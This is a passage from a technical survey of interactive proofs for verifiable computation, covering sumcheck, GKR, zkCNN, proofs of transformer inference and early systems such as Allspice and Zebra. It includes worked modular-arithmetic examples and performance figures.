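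These savings are possible because the sumchecks can be chained. A sumcheck that starts from a claim about Z̃ ends with a claim about Ỹ at a random point. If Y is the output of an earlier step, the verifier can check that claim with another sumcheck.

In Slalom and Maverick, the client must keep its random vectors secret because it reuses them, whereas the sumcheck verifier reveals each challenge right after receiving the message it tests, when knowing it no longer helps the prover cheat. The verifier needs new challenges for each proof, so it also needs the value of W̃ at a new point each time. Unless a polynomial commitment supplies that value, the verifier must read all the weights to compute it. It can do this in advance by choosing a point, evaluating W̃ there as it streams the weights, and storing only the point and the result. It must keep the point secret until the proof begins and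 can use it for only one proof.

Freivalds' check still has two advantages over sumcheck. The server does no work beyond computing the product, and the check takes a single message instead of one round trip per variable. Qwen3-32B has 257 products with weight matrices. Proving them one after another with sumcheck, at 13 or more rounds each, takes over 3,300 round trips. At 50 milliseconds per trip, the verifier would wait almost three minutes for network delay alone. This is a strong reason to replace the verifier's challenges with hashes, which removes the waiting but changes the security argument.

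### Convolutions as sparse matrix products

A convolution computes a weighted sum of the pixels under its filter at each position, so it is equivalent to a matrix product. For a row of four pixels and a filter (a, b), the matrix has the rows (a, b, 0, 0), (0, a, b, 0) and (0, 0, a, b). Ghodsi and colleagues treat convolutional layers this way, as ordinary layers with sparse weight matrices.

The approach is simple but wasteful. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so the matrix for one filter has about 2.5 billion entries. With a 3 by 3 filter, all but nine entries in each row are zero, and those nine are the same in every row. A prover that skips the zeros still does about as many multiplications to combine the rows as the convolution itself takes for one image. It can offset this work only by proving a batch of images together.

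### zkCNN: sumcheck over the Fourier transform

*zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021), a proof system for image networks, replaces the sparse matrix with the fast Fourier transform. Sliding a filter over a row of pixels is the same as multiplying two polynomials, one with the pixels as coefficients and one with the filter's entries in reverse order. A quick way to multiply polynomials is to evaluate both at enough points, multiply the two values at each point, and interpolate the product from the results.

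The transform evaluates a polynomial at the powers of a field element ω whose N-th power is 1. Modulo 101 and for N = 4, ω = 10 works, because 10² = 100 = −1. To multiply 1 + 2x by 3 + 4x, we evaluate both at 1, 10, −1 and −10, which gives (3, 21, −1, −19) for the first and (7, 43, −1, −37) for the second. Their pairwise products reduce to (21, −6, 1, −4). The inverse transform turns these into (3, 10, 8, 0), the coefficients of (1 + 2x)(3 + 4x) = 3 + 10x + 8x².

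The proof goes through these steps backwards, starting from a claim about the extension of the output at a random point.

1. A sumcheck for the inverse transform reduces it to a claim about the list of pairwise products.
2. A sumcheck for the pairwise multiplication reduces that to claims about the two transformed lists.
3. Sumchecks for the forward transforms reduce those to claims about the image and the filter.

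The Fourier steps are matrix products, since the transform multiplies a list by the N-by-N matrix with entries ω^(ij), so Thaler's identity applies. Blending the rows of a general N-by-N matrix takes N² steps, but this one has a shortcut. For N = 4, with a row point (u₁, u₀), the blended entry in column j is

((1 − u₁) + u₁ω^(2j)) · ((1 − u₀) + u₀ω^j)

Larger transforms have one such factor per bit of the row number. Many columns share the same factors (here ω^(2j) takes only two values), so the prover can build the blended row in time proportional to N. Computing the transform takes on the order of N log N steps, which is why Liu and colleagues say that proving it is asymptotically faster than computing it.

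The sum for the pairwise multiplication in step 2 needs an extra factor. The product of two multilinear extensions has degree 2 in each variable, so it is not the multilinear extension of the products. The extra factor is the equality polynomial, which is the product of ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) over each pair of corresponding bits a and b. At 0/1 points it is 1 if the two points are equal and 0 otherwise, so it picks out the right term. The round polynomials then have degree 3.

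For one n-by-n image and one filter, the prover's extra work is proportional to n², regardless of the filter's size. Liu and colleagues used these protocols to prove a classification by the image network VGG16 in 88.3 seconds.

### Convolutions with many channels

Real layers apply many filters at once. The input is a stack of images, called channels, and each output channel needs its own filter for every input channel. Balbás, Fiore and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modular Sumcheck Proofs with Applications to Machine Learning and Image Processing* that zkCNN then requires a lot of computation, because the prover has to pad every small filter with zeros to the size of the image before transforming it. The prover also has to prove three operations (transform, multiplication, inverse transform) instead of a single convolution.

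One protocol reduces a convolution to a compact matrix product. It first rearranges the input into a table with one row per output position, containing the pixels that the filter covers there. Multiplying this table by a filter, written as a column, gives one output channel, so a single matrix product covers all the channels. Thaler's protocol proves this product. Because each pixel appears in the table several times, a separate sumcheck shows that the table is a correct rearrangement of the input.

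One VGG16 layer uses 3 by 3 filters to turn 128 channels of 56 by 56 pixels into 256 channels of the same size, which takes about 925 million multiplications. Ignoring constant factors, zkCNN's prover processes 32,768 filters padded to 3,136 entries each, or about 103 million values. In the compact version, the rearranged input is a 3,136 by 1,152 matrix (nine columns for each input channel) and the filters form a 1,152 by 256 matrix, about 3.9 million values in all.

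The measured gains are smaller than this ratio. Balbás and colleagues report proofs up to 10 times shorter and proving up to 5 times faster than the previous state of the art. The advantage is largest for small filters, because the rearranged table grows with the filter's size. zkCNN's transform would be better for a filter nearly as large as the image, but image networks rarely use such large filters.

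In *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Qu, Guo and colleagues (2025) claim a protocol in which the prover's work matches the size of the convolution's input and output, which would be about 1.2 million values in the layer above. They report proving VGG16 inference 6.7 times faster than zkCNN.

### When the table values are small

The counts so far treat every field multiplication as one step, but some take much more computation than others. Non-interactive proofs need fields of at least 128 bits, and commitments based on elliptic curves raise this to about 256 bits. Dao and colleagues count about 36 machine multiplications for one multiplication in a 256-bit field. If one of the factors fits into a single 64-bit machine word, the multiplication takes 9. Multiplying two such small numbers takes even less computation.

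The entries of an integer model are small, often 8 bits, so the sumcheck tables start with small entries. In the dot-product example, the prover computes 8 + t + 2t² from single digits, but then the first challenge enters every entry of the folded tables. A real challenge is drawn at random from the whole field and is usually large, so from the second round on the prover multiplies large numbers together.

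Dao and colleagues therefore postpone the folding. Since the tables halve in each round, the first three rounds account for seven eighths of the work, and they involve only three random challenges. The prover can treat the first k variables together. For a sum of products of two tables, the polynomial in those variables has degree at most 2 in each, so 3^k numbers determine it (27 for three rounds). The prover computes these numbers from the small table entries and uses them to derive the messages for all k rounds as the challenges arrive. It then folds the tables once, to 1/2^k of their original length. k can't be very large, because each additional round increases the number of small multiplications by a factor of 1.5.

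They also require fewer reductions modulo p. When the prover adds up many products, it can keep the running total as an ordinary integer and reduce it once at the end. This especially helps with matrix products, where most of the prover's work is blending the rows of W. If the prover first computes the n blending weights, each blended entry is a sum of products of a small integer and a field element. In a 256-bit field, each product then takes about 4 machine multiplications, compared with 36 for a full field multiplication.

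Neither technique changes what the verifier sees or the soundness error. A prover that works modulo a 31-bit prime gains less from them. The challenges still have to come from a larger extension field to keep the error low. If that field has degree 4, multiplying two of its elements takes about 9 multiplications modulo the prime, compared with 4 when one factor is an integer modulo the prime.

Dao and colleagues measured the gains in Jolt, which proves that a processor ran a program correctly and, for long programs, spends 65 to 70% of its proving time on sumchecks. One part of Jolt ran up to 10.9 times faster and used up to 17.5 times less memory than a version without their optimisations. The optimised version also used a further technique that alters the protocol's first message. They did not test neural networks, where matrix products are only sums of products of two tables. Jolt also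 uses sumchecks over products of up to 32 tables, mainly for table lookups. For 32 tables, their method cuts the large multiplications per term of the sum from 992 to 190, and in tests such sumchecks ran 1.7 to 2.2 times faster.

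## How are the layers of a network joined into one proof?

The sumcheck for a matrix product ends with a claim about the previous layer, so the verifier can chain sumchecks back to the network's input, which it knows. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum developed such a chain for general computations in their 2008 paper *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles*. Cryptographers call it the GKR protocol.

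Earlier theory often gave the prover, named Merlin after the wizard, unlimited computing power. MIT's *GKR Protocol* lecture notes (2026) give the example of Adi Shamir's proof system from the early 1990s, whose prover needs time exponential in the memory that the computation uses. The GKR prover's work is only polynomial in the size of the computation, so an ordinary server can do it.

### Circuits and the layer equation

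The protocol applies to an arithmetic circuit, whose gates each add or multiply two field elements. The circuit is arranged in layers, with the output at layer 0 and the input at layer d, and each gate reads two values from the layer numbered one higher. For example, if the inputs are 3 and 5 and arithmetic is modulo 101, the two gates in layer 1 compute 3 + 5 = 8 and 3 · 5 = 15. The output gate multiplies these to get 120, which is 19 modulo 101.

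GKR works back from the output to the input. At each layer, the verifier asks the server for the value of the layer's multilinear extension at a random point, which depends on every gate in the layer. A simpler verifier could ask for the two values that feed the output gate, check them against the output, pick one at random and repeat this back to the input. If the output is wrong, at least one of the two values must be wrong too, but at each layer the verifier may pick the correct one and miss the error. For a circuit with 20 layers, the MIT staff's analysis puts this verifier's chance of catching the server at only one in a million.

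Let Vᵢ be the table of gate values in layer i. Two further tables describe the wiring. The entry addᵢ(p, b, c) is 1 if gate p in layer i adds gates b and c of layer i + 1, and 0 otherwise, and multᵢ does the same for multiplications. With add and mult now standing for the multilinear extensions of these tables, the following holds for every point z:

Ṽᵢ(z) = Σ_{b,c} [ addᵢ(z, b, c) · (Ṽᵢ₊₁(b) + Ṽᵢ₊₁(c)) + multᵢ(z, b, c) · Ṽᵢ₊₁(b) · Ṽᵢ₊₁(c) ]

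The sum runs over all pairs of gates in layer i + 1. If z is the label of a real gate, every term is zero except the one for that gate's two inputs, and that term equals the gate's value. The two sides therefore agree at every gate label, and since both have degree at most one in each coordinate of z, they are equal everywhere. The 2008 version also sums over the gates of layer i, which adds rounds. In *Sumcheck, MLEs and GKR*, a set of notes on these protocols, Bloemen credits the shorter form to later work by Thaler.

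### Following a claim back to the input

In the example, each layer below the output has two values, so one bit labels each value. The extensions are Ṽ₁(t) = 8 + 7t and Ṽ₂(t) = 3 + 2t. The output gate multiplies the values of gates 0 and 1, so its wiring polynomial is (1 − b)c.

1. The server claims that the output is 19. The two parties run a sumcheck on the sum of (1 − b)c · Ṽ₁(b) · Ṽ₁(c). The server's first message is 120 − 15b − 105b², whose values at 0 and 1 are 120 and 0, which add up to 19 modulo 101. The verifier draws the challenges b = 2 and c = 4, and the remaining claim is −3,168.
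2. To check this claim, the verifier computes the wiring polynomial itself, which gives (1 − 2) · 4 = −4. It also needs Ṽ₁(2) and Ṽ₁(4), which it doesn't know. The server states that they are 22 and 36, and −4 · 22 · 36 is indeed −3,168.
3. There are now two claims about layer 1, and the verifier merges them into one. The server sends the polynomial h(t) = 22 + 14t, which should give the values of Ṽ₁ along the line 2 + 2t through the two points. The verifier checks that h(0) = 22 and h(1) = 36, then draws t = 5. The new claim is that Ṽ₁(12) = 92.
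4. For layer 1, the wiring polynomials are (1 − z)(1 − b)c for the addition and z(1 − b)c for the multiplication. At z = 12 the layer equation gives −11 · 8 + 12 · 15 = 92, as it should. A sumcheck with the challenges 3 and 2 ends with the server's statements that Ṽ₂(3) = 9 and Ṽ₂(2) = 7.
5. Layer 2 is the input, so the verifier computes 3 + 2 · 3 = 9 and 3 + 2 · 2 = 7 itself, and accepts.

If the server had claimed 20, it would have had to send a false polynomial in the first sumcheck, and the claim in step 2 would almost certainly have been false too. It could then pass step 2 only by misstating Ṽ₁(2) or Ṽ₁(4), which would make h false. The error would almost certainly carry down through the layers in this way to the input, where the verifier knows the true values.

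Without the merging step, the number of claims would double with every layer, reaching a million after 20. In general, the line runs through two points with s coordinates each, and h has degree at most s. A false h agrees with the true one for at most s of the p possible values of t, so merging adds at most s/p to the soundness error. The sumcheck for a layer has 2s rounds of degree 2 and adds at most 4s/p. For 20 layers of about a million gates each, with p = 2^61 − 1, the total soundness error is below one in 10^15. *Streaming Verification in Data Analysis* (2015) states that the field must have at least on the order of d · log S elements for a circuit of depth d with S gates. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof of the central probability bound, but the step from that bound to the verifier's soundness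 is proved on paper.

The two claims can also be handled without a line polynomial. The MIT staff keep both claims and run two sumchecks with the same challenges, so that both end at the same two points of the next layer. Alternatively, the verifier can draw random coefficients α and β and run one sumcheck on α times the first claim plus β times the second. This works because z appears only in the wiring polynomials, so the prover can use α · add(u, b, c) + β · add(v, b, c) in place of add(z, b, c), where u and v are the points of the two claims, and do the same for mult.

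### What it costs, and the condition on the wiring

*Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler, 2011) restates the original theorem. For a circuit with n inputs, the protocol takes on the order of d log S rounds and sends about as many field elements. The verifier runs in roughly n + d time, up to factors of log S, and the prover runs in time polynomial in S. In the example with 20 layers of a million gates, each layer takes 40 rounds. For the whole circuit of 21 million gates, the server sends about 2,800 field elements, or 22 kilobytes at 8 bytes per element.

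The verifier's time is this short only if it can evaluate add and mult quickly at a random point. Bloemen describes a method that works for any wiring, but it takes about eight multiplications per gate, which is more work than running the circuit. Many circuits have a shortcut. Take a layer of multiplications in which gate p reads gates 2p and 2p + 1, as in a binary tree. In binary, the labels of those two gates are the label of p followed by a 0 or a 1. The wiring polynomial is therefore a product with one factor for each bit of p,

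zₖbₖcₖ + (1 − zₖ)(1 − bₖ)(1 − cₖ),

times (1 − b′)c′ for the last bits b′ and c′ of the two labels. For a million gates, that is 20 such factors.

The 2008 theorem requires that a program with very little memory can generate the circuit, so the verifier never has to store the circuit, though it may still need a lot of time. Cormode and colleagues point out that if there is no shortcut for evaluating the wiring, the verifier can do it before it sees any input, since the wiring doesn't depend on the input. It then has to choose its challenges in advance and keep them secret. The prover can also commit to the wiring polynomials and prove their values, but this makes the protocol an argument rather than a proof.

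### How the prover's work became linear

A prover that computes the 2008 protocol's sum term by term has to compute as many as 10^18 terms for a layer with a million gates. Cormode and colleagues noticed that with multilinear extensions of the wiring tables, each gate contributes to only one term of each of the prover's messages, so the prover can compute a message in one pass over the gates. Each layer needs about 3 log S passes, so the total time is on the order of S log S.

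Cormode and colleagues also allowed other kinds of gates. A gate that raises its input to the eighth power makes the prover's messages longer but replaces several layers of multiplications, which cut the number of messages by a factor of three in their tests. A large sum can also be a single gate with many inputs instead of a tree of additions. Comparisons were harder because they knew of no compact arithmetic circuit that tests whether x > y, which the common activation function ReLU depends on. Newer systems use table lookups for this test.

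The log S factor still made the prover more than ten times slower for circuits of a few million gates. Folding removes this factor for a dot product, but it doesn't help here because the 2008 sum has a variable for every bit of three gate labels. For the first two thirds of the rounds, the sum therefore has more terms than there are gates, and the prover can't combine gates that belong to the same term.

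Thaler removed the factor in 2013 for circuits with regular wiring, in which simple changes to the bits of a gate's label give the labels of its two inputs. For the tree of multiplications, the layer equation becomes

Ṽᵢ(z) = Σ_p eq(z, p) · Ṽᵢ₊₁(p, 0) · Ṽᵢ₊₁(p, 1)

where eq is the equality polynomial from the convolution protocols. This sum has one term per gate of layer i, so the prover can fold its tables as before, and its time is proportional to S. In Thaler's tests it ran at least 200 times faster than the earlier implementation. Merging is also easier. The sumcheck ends with claims at the points (r, 0) and (r, 1), which differ in one coordinate, so h has degree 1 and the two stated values already determine it.

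Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Libra*, extended the linear running time to layered circuits with any wiring. Their prover splits the sumcheck into two phases, one for the variables of b and one for those of c. For the multiplication gates, it rewrites the sum as

Σ_b Ṽᵢ₊₁(b) · H(b), where H(b) = Σ_c multᵢ(z, b, c) · Ṽᵢ₊₁(c)

The table H has one entry for each gate of layer i + 1. A gate p that reads b and c adds eq(z, p) · Vᵢ₊₁(c) only to the entry H(b), so the prover can fill the whole table in one pass over the gates. The first phase is then a sumcheck on the product of two tables, like the dot product in the previous section. By the end of this phase, a random point u has replaced b, and Ṽᵢ₊₁(u) is a single number. The prover makes another pass over the gates, adding eq(z, p) · eq(u, b) to entry c of a new table, and the second phase is also a sumcheck on two tables. Addition gates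 work the same way. The wiring no longer affects the prover's asymptotic running time, but the verifier still has to evaluate add and mult. Xie and colleagues claim fast verification only for circuits that meet the uniformity condition.

All of these versions require a layered circuit. If a gate needs a value from 30 layers earlier, a chain of gates has to copy the value forward through the layers between. In the worst case, according to Cormode and colleagues, this multiplies the size of the circuit by its depth. In *Doubly Efficient Interactive Proofs for General Arithmetic Circuits with Linear Prover Time*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues generalise the protocol to arbitrary circuits while keeping the prover's running time strictly linear in the number of gates. Several later layers can then produce claims about the same earlier layer, and the verifier has to merge these claims before continuing.

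### Why neural networks suit the protocol

The verifier's work grows with the depth of the circuit, and neural networks are shallow for their size. Qwen2.5-32B has only 64 blocks, each with perhaps a few dozen steps.

The matrix products don't need gates either, since a single sumcheck proves each one using Thaler's identity. That sumcheck contains no add or mult polynomial, so the verifier doesn't evaluate any wiring polynomials for the products.

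The steps between the products are also regular. Adding two tables takes no sumcheck. If U = X + F, then Ũ(r) = X̃(r) + F̃(r), so the server states the two values and the verifier checks their sum. For an element-wise product, the equality polynomial pairs up the entries. An activation function applies the same small circuit to every entry, and a network applies the same layers to every token or image in a batch. In Thaler's 2013 protocol for repeated computations, the verifier processes the wiring of only one copy of the circuit, and the prover takes time on the order of B · S · log S for B copies with S gates each.

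A layered protocol can handle residual connections, which carry a value past several layers, without gates that copy the value through each layer. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each block adds its input X to the output A of its attention step, so U = X + A. A claim about Ũ(r) splits into one about X̃(r), which the verifier sets aside, and one about Ã(r). The sumchecks for the attention step reduce the claim about Ã(r) to claims about X̃ at other points, and the verifier merges these with the claim about X̃(r).

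A block can leave many claims about the same table, since attention uses X for several matrix products. The line method is inefficient for many claims because the curve through k points has degree k − 1, so h has degree up to (k − 1)s. With 12 claims about a table of a million entries, the degree can reach 220, and the prover would have to evaluate the table's extension at about that many points. A sumcheck takes far less work. The verifier combines the claims with random coefficients, and the combination is again a sum over the table. In the small example, combining the claims Ṽ₁(2) = 22 and Ṽ₁(4) = 36 with coefficients 3 and 1 gives 3 · 22 + 36 = 102. This equals a weighted sum of the gate values, −6 · 8 + 10 · 15, where the weights come from the equality polynomials at the two points. A sumcheck on that sum ends with a single claim about Ṽ₁.

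### Settling the last claims

At the end of the chain, the verifier holds a claim about the network's input and at least one claim about each weight matrix. It can check these claims by evaluating the multilinear extensions itself. Thaler describes two ways to do this for a table of n entries. The first takes time proportional to n, but it builds a table of all the blending weights and so needs memory for n numbers. The second computes each blending weight when its entry arrives, which takes log n times longer but only requires the verifier to store the point and a running total.

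Evaluating the input takes little work. Evaluating the weights takes at least one multiplication per weight, or about 31 billion for the matrices of Qwen2.5-32B, roughly the work of generating one token. A verifier that checks a single token therefore saves nothing, but if 1,024 tokens are proved together, it does about 0.1% of the work of computing the matrix products. The result is a true interactive proof, but the verifier must have the weights or have evaluated them earlier at a secret point.

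Otherwise the server can prove the value of W̃ with a polynomial commitment, which turns the protocol into an argument. Libra combines GKR with such a scheme. It needs a one-time trusted setup, which produces public parameters that work for every later statement (Hacking Distributed blog, *Libra*, 2020). Commitments also add to the prover's work, often a great deal, because many use elliptic curve operations, which are much slower than field multiplications.

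### A transformer with agreed weights

*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines these parts in GKR-HND, a protocol for transformers. The protocol uses a special architecture that splits a transformer into a polynomial backbone, made of matrix products, element-wise products and quadratic activations, and small correction networks that supply the normalisation factors. The proof covers only the backbone and takes the correction values as given.

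Before any request, the model's publisher submits the weights to a trusted registrar, who publishes a commitment to each weight table: six matrices and two normalisation vectors per block. For each request, the proof of a block starts from a claim about its output and goes backwards:

- The verifier splits the output into the residual and the feed-forward result, and sumchecks take the feed-forward claim back through its two weight matrices and the activation.
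- This gives another claim about the attention step's output, which the verifier merges with the one about the residual.
- Separate sumchecks for each attention head lead back to the three matrices that attention computes from the block's input, and the verifier merges the heads' claims into one per matrix.
- Three more weight products lead to the block's input, where the last merge includes the claim from the first residual connection.

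With eight heads this takes 22 sumchecks for matrix products, and the server opens the commitments for the six weight matrices.

In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the server publishes the full output of every block, and the verifier checks that it equals the next block's input, instead of continuing the chain of claims from one block to the next. This lets different machines prove or check the blocks in parallel, but the server has to send a lot more data. The server also publishes the quotient and remainder of every rounding step. A separate worker checks these one by one and evaluates the published tables at the verifier's points. The verifier therefore has to trust that the server and the worker don't collude. If they did, the commitments would still protect the claims about the weights, but not the other checks.

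In the main experiment, proving one block of a 32-million-parameter model for eight tokens took 41 seconds on one processor thread. Checking the proof and the published numbers took 0.21 seconds, while recomputing the block with the weights in memory took 0.09 seconds. The proof was 19 kilobytes, but the published numbers came to 2.1 megabytes per block. For a 124-million-parameter model, proving all 12 blocks took about 18 minutes and checking them took 2.8 seconds.

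The verifier was therefore slower than recomputation, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment was too small for verification to save time. A block's matrices hold about 3 million weights, so eight tokens need only about 25 million multiplications, which take less time than checking six commitment openings. The client benefits from not needing the weights, but the verifier loads 126 megabytes of setup parameters, more than the 100 megabytes that the weights of all eight blocks would take at 32 bits each.

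The sumcheck part should scale better. In a separate test on random data, increasing the number of tokens from 32 to 128 raised the verifier's time only from 0.279 to 0.288 seconds and the prover's from 2.6 to 3.7 seconds. That test left out the published rounding data, which grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens. The proof also doesn't cover the embedding of the input tokens, the correction networks, the final output layer or the choice of the next token, so a client can't yet use it to check a complete reply.

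## What did the first working systems achieve between 2012 and 2016?

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol has a prover that runs in polynomial time, which can still be far too slow to use. In *A hybrid architecture for interactive verifiable computation*, Vu, Setty and colleagues (2013) estimated that verifying a matrix product with a naive implementation of such theory would take hundreds of trillions of processor-years. By then, several research prototypes could verify one in minutes or hours, though only for small matrices.

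### Counting items with a circuit

Cormode and colleagues implemented GKR with their faster prover, over the field with p = 2^61 − 1 elements. One of their benchmarks counts the distinct items in a data stream. The input lists how often each of 131,072 possible items occurred, and the circuit counts the nonzero entries. By Fermat's little theorem, a^(p−1) is 1 in this field for every nonzero a, and 0 for a = 0, so the circuit raises every entry to the power p − 1 and adds up the results.

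This takes more than 100 gates per entry, or 16 million in total. The prover needed 553 seconds, and the two parties exchanged 87 kilobytes over 3,730 rounds. Special gates for eighth powers and large sums reduced the prover's time to 433 seconds and the number of rounds to 1,310. The verifier took about a hundredth of a second in both cases.

Much of the prover's work came from the circuit. When summing the squares of the entries, the circuit-based prover handled about 20,000 entries per second, while a protocol that runs one sumcheck directly on that sum handled at least 20 million.

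Cormode and colleagues used a separate one-message protocol to verify a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix times a vector, instead of building a circuit for matrix products. The server sends only the result, and the verifier checks it against fingerprints that it computed while reading the matrix, much as Slalom's client uses its precomputed vectors. The server took 1.6 seconds and the verifier 4.3, so the verifier saved no time, but it stored only 78 kilobytes instead of the 763-megabyte matrix.

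### A GPU as the prover

Each gate contributes its own term to the prover's messages, so a GPU can compute many terms at once and add them up. Thaler, Roberts and colleagues built such a prover in *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (2012). A circuit with tens of millions of gates didn't fit in the memory of GPUs at the time, so the program kept the circuit in the computer's main memory and copied it to the GPU layer by layer. This works because GKR involves only two layers at a time.

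Their circuit for a 256 by 256 matrix product had 42.3 million gates. About 33.5 million of these do the multiplications and additions, and most of the others use Fermat's little theorem again to compare each entry of the product with the server's claim. The GPU prover took 39.6 seconds and the sequential one 1,658 seconds, while a plain program computed the product in 0.08 seconds. Even with the GPU, the server was about 500 times slower than it would have been without a proof.

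Thaler and colleagues expected this factor to fall below 100 for larger matrices, partly because the plain program slows down sharply once the matrices no longer fit into the processor's cache. They summarise their slowdowns as 100 to 500 times, but their worst benchmark, counting nonzero entries, was about 25,000 times slower with a proof.

For a 512 by 512 matrix product, the verifier took 0.12 seconds, while computing the product without a proof took 7.1 seconds. The sequential prover took 3.11 hours and exchanged 138 kilobytes with the verifier.

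Thaler and colleagues compared this with Habanero, an argument system by Srinath Setty and others. Habanero's server took 17 days to prove a batch of 111 products of 400 by 400 matrices, or 3.7 hours per product. The verifier worked for about a second per product, and the two sides exchanged 157 megabytes per product. Thaler and colleagues estimated that without the batch, each product would take about 100 times more. They took Habanero's numbers from its publication and didn't run the two systems on the same machine. Habanero also tolerated a soundness error as high as 7/9.

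The GPU experiments also suggested a limit for any protocol that writes the computation out as a circuit. Copying the circuit to the card took longer than evaluating it on the CPU, so Thaler and colleagues concluded that no GPU prover of that generation could beat a plain sequential program. Thaler's identity for matrix products, published the next year, avoids this limit because it needs no such circuit.

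### Allspice: choosing a protocol for each program

Vu and colleagues built Allspice, which compiles a program from a high-level language, predicts how much computation verification would take under several protocols, and uses the one that needs the least. The options are an interactive proof based on GKR and two arguments, Zaatar and Ginger.

The arguments turn the program into a system of equations whose unknowns include its intermediate values. The verifier sends the server encrypted secret numbers, and the server computes on them to commit to a solution. The verifier then asks random questions about the solution and checks that the answers fit the commitment. The encryption makes proving slow, but the verifier does not have to read the solution.

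Vu and colleagues first removed the output comparison from the GKR circuit. Their verifier starts from the extension of the claimed output at a random point, as in the version of GKR described earlier. For a 128 by 128 matrix product, this change cut the prover's time from 14.3 to 8.3 minutes and the verifier's from 111 to 58 milliseconds. The two parties exchanged 0.7 megabytes.

The verifier saved more than half of the 139 milliseconds it took to compute the product locally, but the local computation used GMP, a library for integers of any size, which is slow for small numbers. Thaler and colleagues' plain program had multiplied 256 by 256 matrices, which takes eight times as many multiplications, in 80 milliseconds. Allspice's verifier would probably have been slower than such a program at the smaller size.

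### Comparisons and help from the prover

A circuit can check a comparison much more easily than it can compute one, provided the server supplies some help values. To test whether a and b differ, the server sends a claimed answer x, which is 0 or 1, and a second number m. The circuit computes

(1 − x)(a − b) and (a − b)m − x

and the verifier requires both to be zero. If a and b differ, the first expression forces x = 1, and the server makes the second zero by choosing m as the inverse of a − b. If they are equal, the second expression forces x = 0. Modulo 101, with a = 12 and b = 4, the server sends x = 1 and m = 38, since 8 · 38 = 304 = 3 · 101 + 1. Testing whether a < b is much harder because the circuit has to work with individual bits. With the 128-bit prime in Allspice, each such test adds about 134 gates to every layer.

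The original GKR protocol does not support help values because its verifier knows the whole input. Allspice adds them to the input, so the verifier must receive and process all of them. If a program makes a comparison at nearly every step, as in sorting, this takes the verifier longer than running the program. In an argument such as Zaatar or the later Libra, the server commits to the help values instead of sending them all to the verifier.

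### When does verification pay off?

Programs with help values rarely have regular wiring, so Allspice's verifier needs about 11 multiplications per gate to evaluate the wiring polynomials. Vu and colleagues therefore batch runs of the same program on different inputs and use the same challenges for every run, so the verifier evaluates these polynomials only once per batch.

If this shared work takes F seconds, checking each run takes c more seconds, and computing a run locally takes t, the verifier breaks even at F/(t − c) runs. If c is larger than t, no batch is large enough. For the 128 by 128 matrix product, Vu and colleagues report these results for Allspice's three options, with Ginger's estimated from a cost model:

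| Protocol | Prover time per product | Products needed to break even | Data sent for that batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof with batching | 8.4 minutes | 47 | 33.4 MB |
| Zaatar | 17.1 minutes | 4,400 | 6.8 GB |
| Ginger | 34.8 hours | about 2 million | 0.3 TB |

These batch sizes are based only on the verifier's time. With the interactive proof, the server takes about 6.6 hours to process 47 products, which the client could have computed in about 6.6 seconds. With Zaatar, the server takes about 52 days on one machine to process a batch of break-even size.

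The interactive proof also needed the smallest batches to break even on evaluating polynomials (7 runs) and finding roots by bisection (15 runs). For clustering, longest common subsequences and shortest paths, it never broke even because the number of comparisons grew with the running time. Allspice used Zaatar for these, and its prover took between 9 and 18 minutes per run. Vu and colleagues left out Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two strings differ, because reading the input takes about as long as computing the answer.

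Allspice also had the same limits as the other systems. The compiler has to unroll every loop, so it needs to know in advance how many times each one runs, and the circuit computes both branches of every conditional. Compiling the benchmarks took hours.

### Pinocchio and other arguments

Other researchers developed arguments with properties that interactive proofs lack. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues (2013), in *Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments for a von Neumann Architecture*, built a system that translates a program's execution into a circuit and produces a short zero-knowledge proof for it. Pinocchio, another argument system, also produces non-interactive proofs that anyone can check. Its setup takes work proportional to the size of the program but serves all later runs, whereas Zaatar's verifier has to repeat its setup for every batch.

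Pinocchio's prover has to do cryptographic work to achieve this. Vu and colleagues count about eight cryptographic operations for each equation in the program, and in the systems they examined, each operation takes several orders of magnitude longer than a field multiplication. The prover in their interactive proof needs no cryptography and does about 24 log G field multiplications per gate in a layer of G gates, or roughly 480 per gate when G is a million.

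Every prover of this period was far slower than plain computation. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) puts the overhead at a factor of 10^5 or more, and usually above 10^7, citing the survey *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015). The GPU prover's overhead, a factor of 500, looks much better partly because it was measured against a program running on a single processor core.

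### Zebra: a slow chip checks a fast one

Wahby and colleagues identified chip manufacturing as a setting where even such an overhead could be worthwhile. A government or company may want a custom chip (an ASIC) but distrust the most advanced factories, which could hide malicious circuitry in the chip. The factories it does trust may be decades behind. India's domestic technology, for example, was 25 years old and 10^8 times worse than the state of the art, measured by the product of chip area and energy.

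In Zebra, an advanced chip from the untrusted factory does the computation and proves the result correct, while an older trusted chip checks the proof. The two chips together, including the work of proving and verifying, must outperform a trusted chip that does the computation directly.

Wahby and colleagues based Zebra on GKR because its prover uses no cryptography and moves data in regular patterns, which suits hardware. They designed both chips in full and evaluated them with detailed models and measurements. For the Fourier transform over a finite field, Zebra matched the trusted chip at about 1,000 points and was two to three times better at larger sizes. For several hundred elliptic curve multiplications in parallel, it was about twice as good. Zebra outperforms the trusted chip only if the technology gap is more than a decade and the computation is naturally an arithmetic circuit with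 tens of thousands of operations. It still had very high overhead compared with running the untrusted chip without a proof.

These results also leave out preparation by a trusted party, who has to evaluate the wiring polynomials at secret points before each run. Zebra's operator receives these values on a preloaded hard drive and regularly needs a new one.

In *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017) included the prover, the verifier and this preparation when they calculated the savings from their next chip system, Giraffe. Most earlier claims of savings had left out the prover, and Zebra's had left out the preparation. By this count, outsourcing gave a net saving only for computations that suit arithmetic circuits and consist of about 30 or more identical parts with different inputs, and only if the untrusted chip was far more advanced than the trusted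 one.

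## What did SafetyNets show, and under what restrictions?

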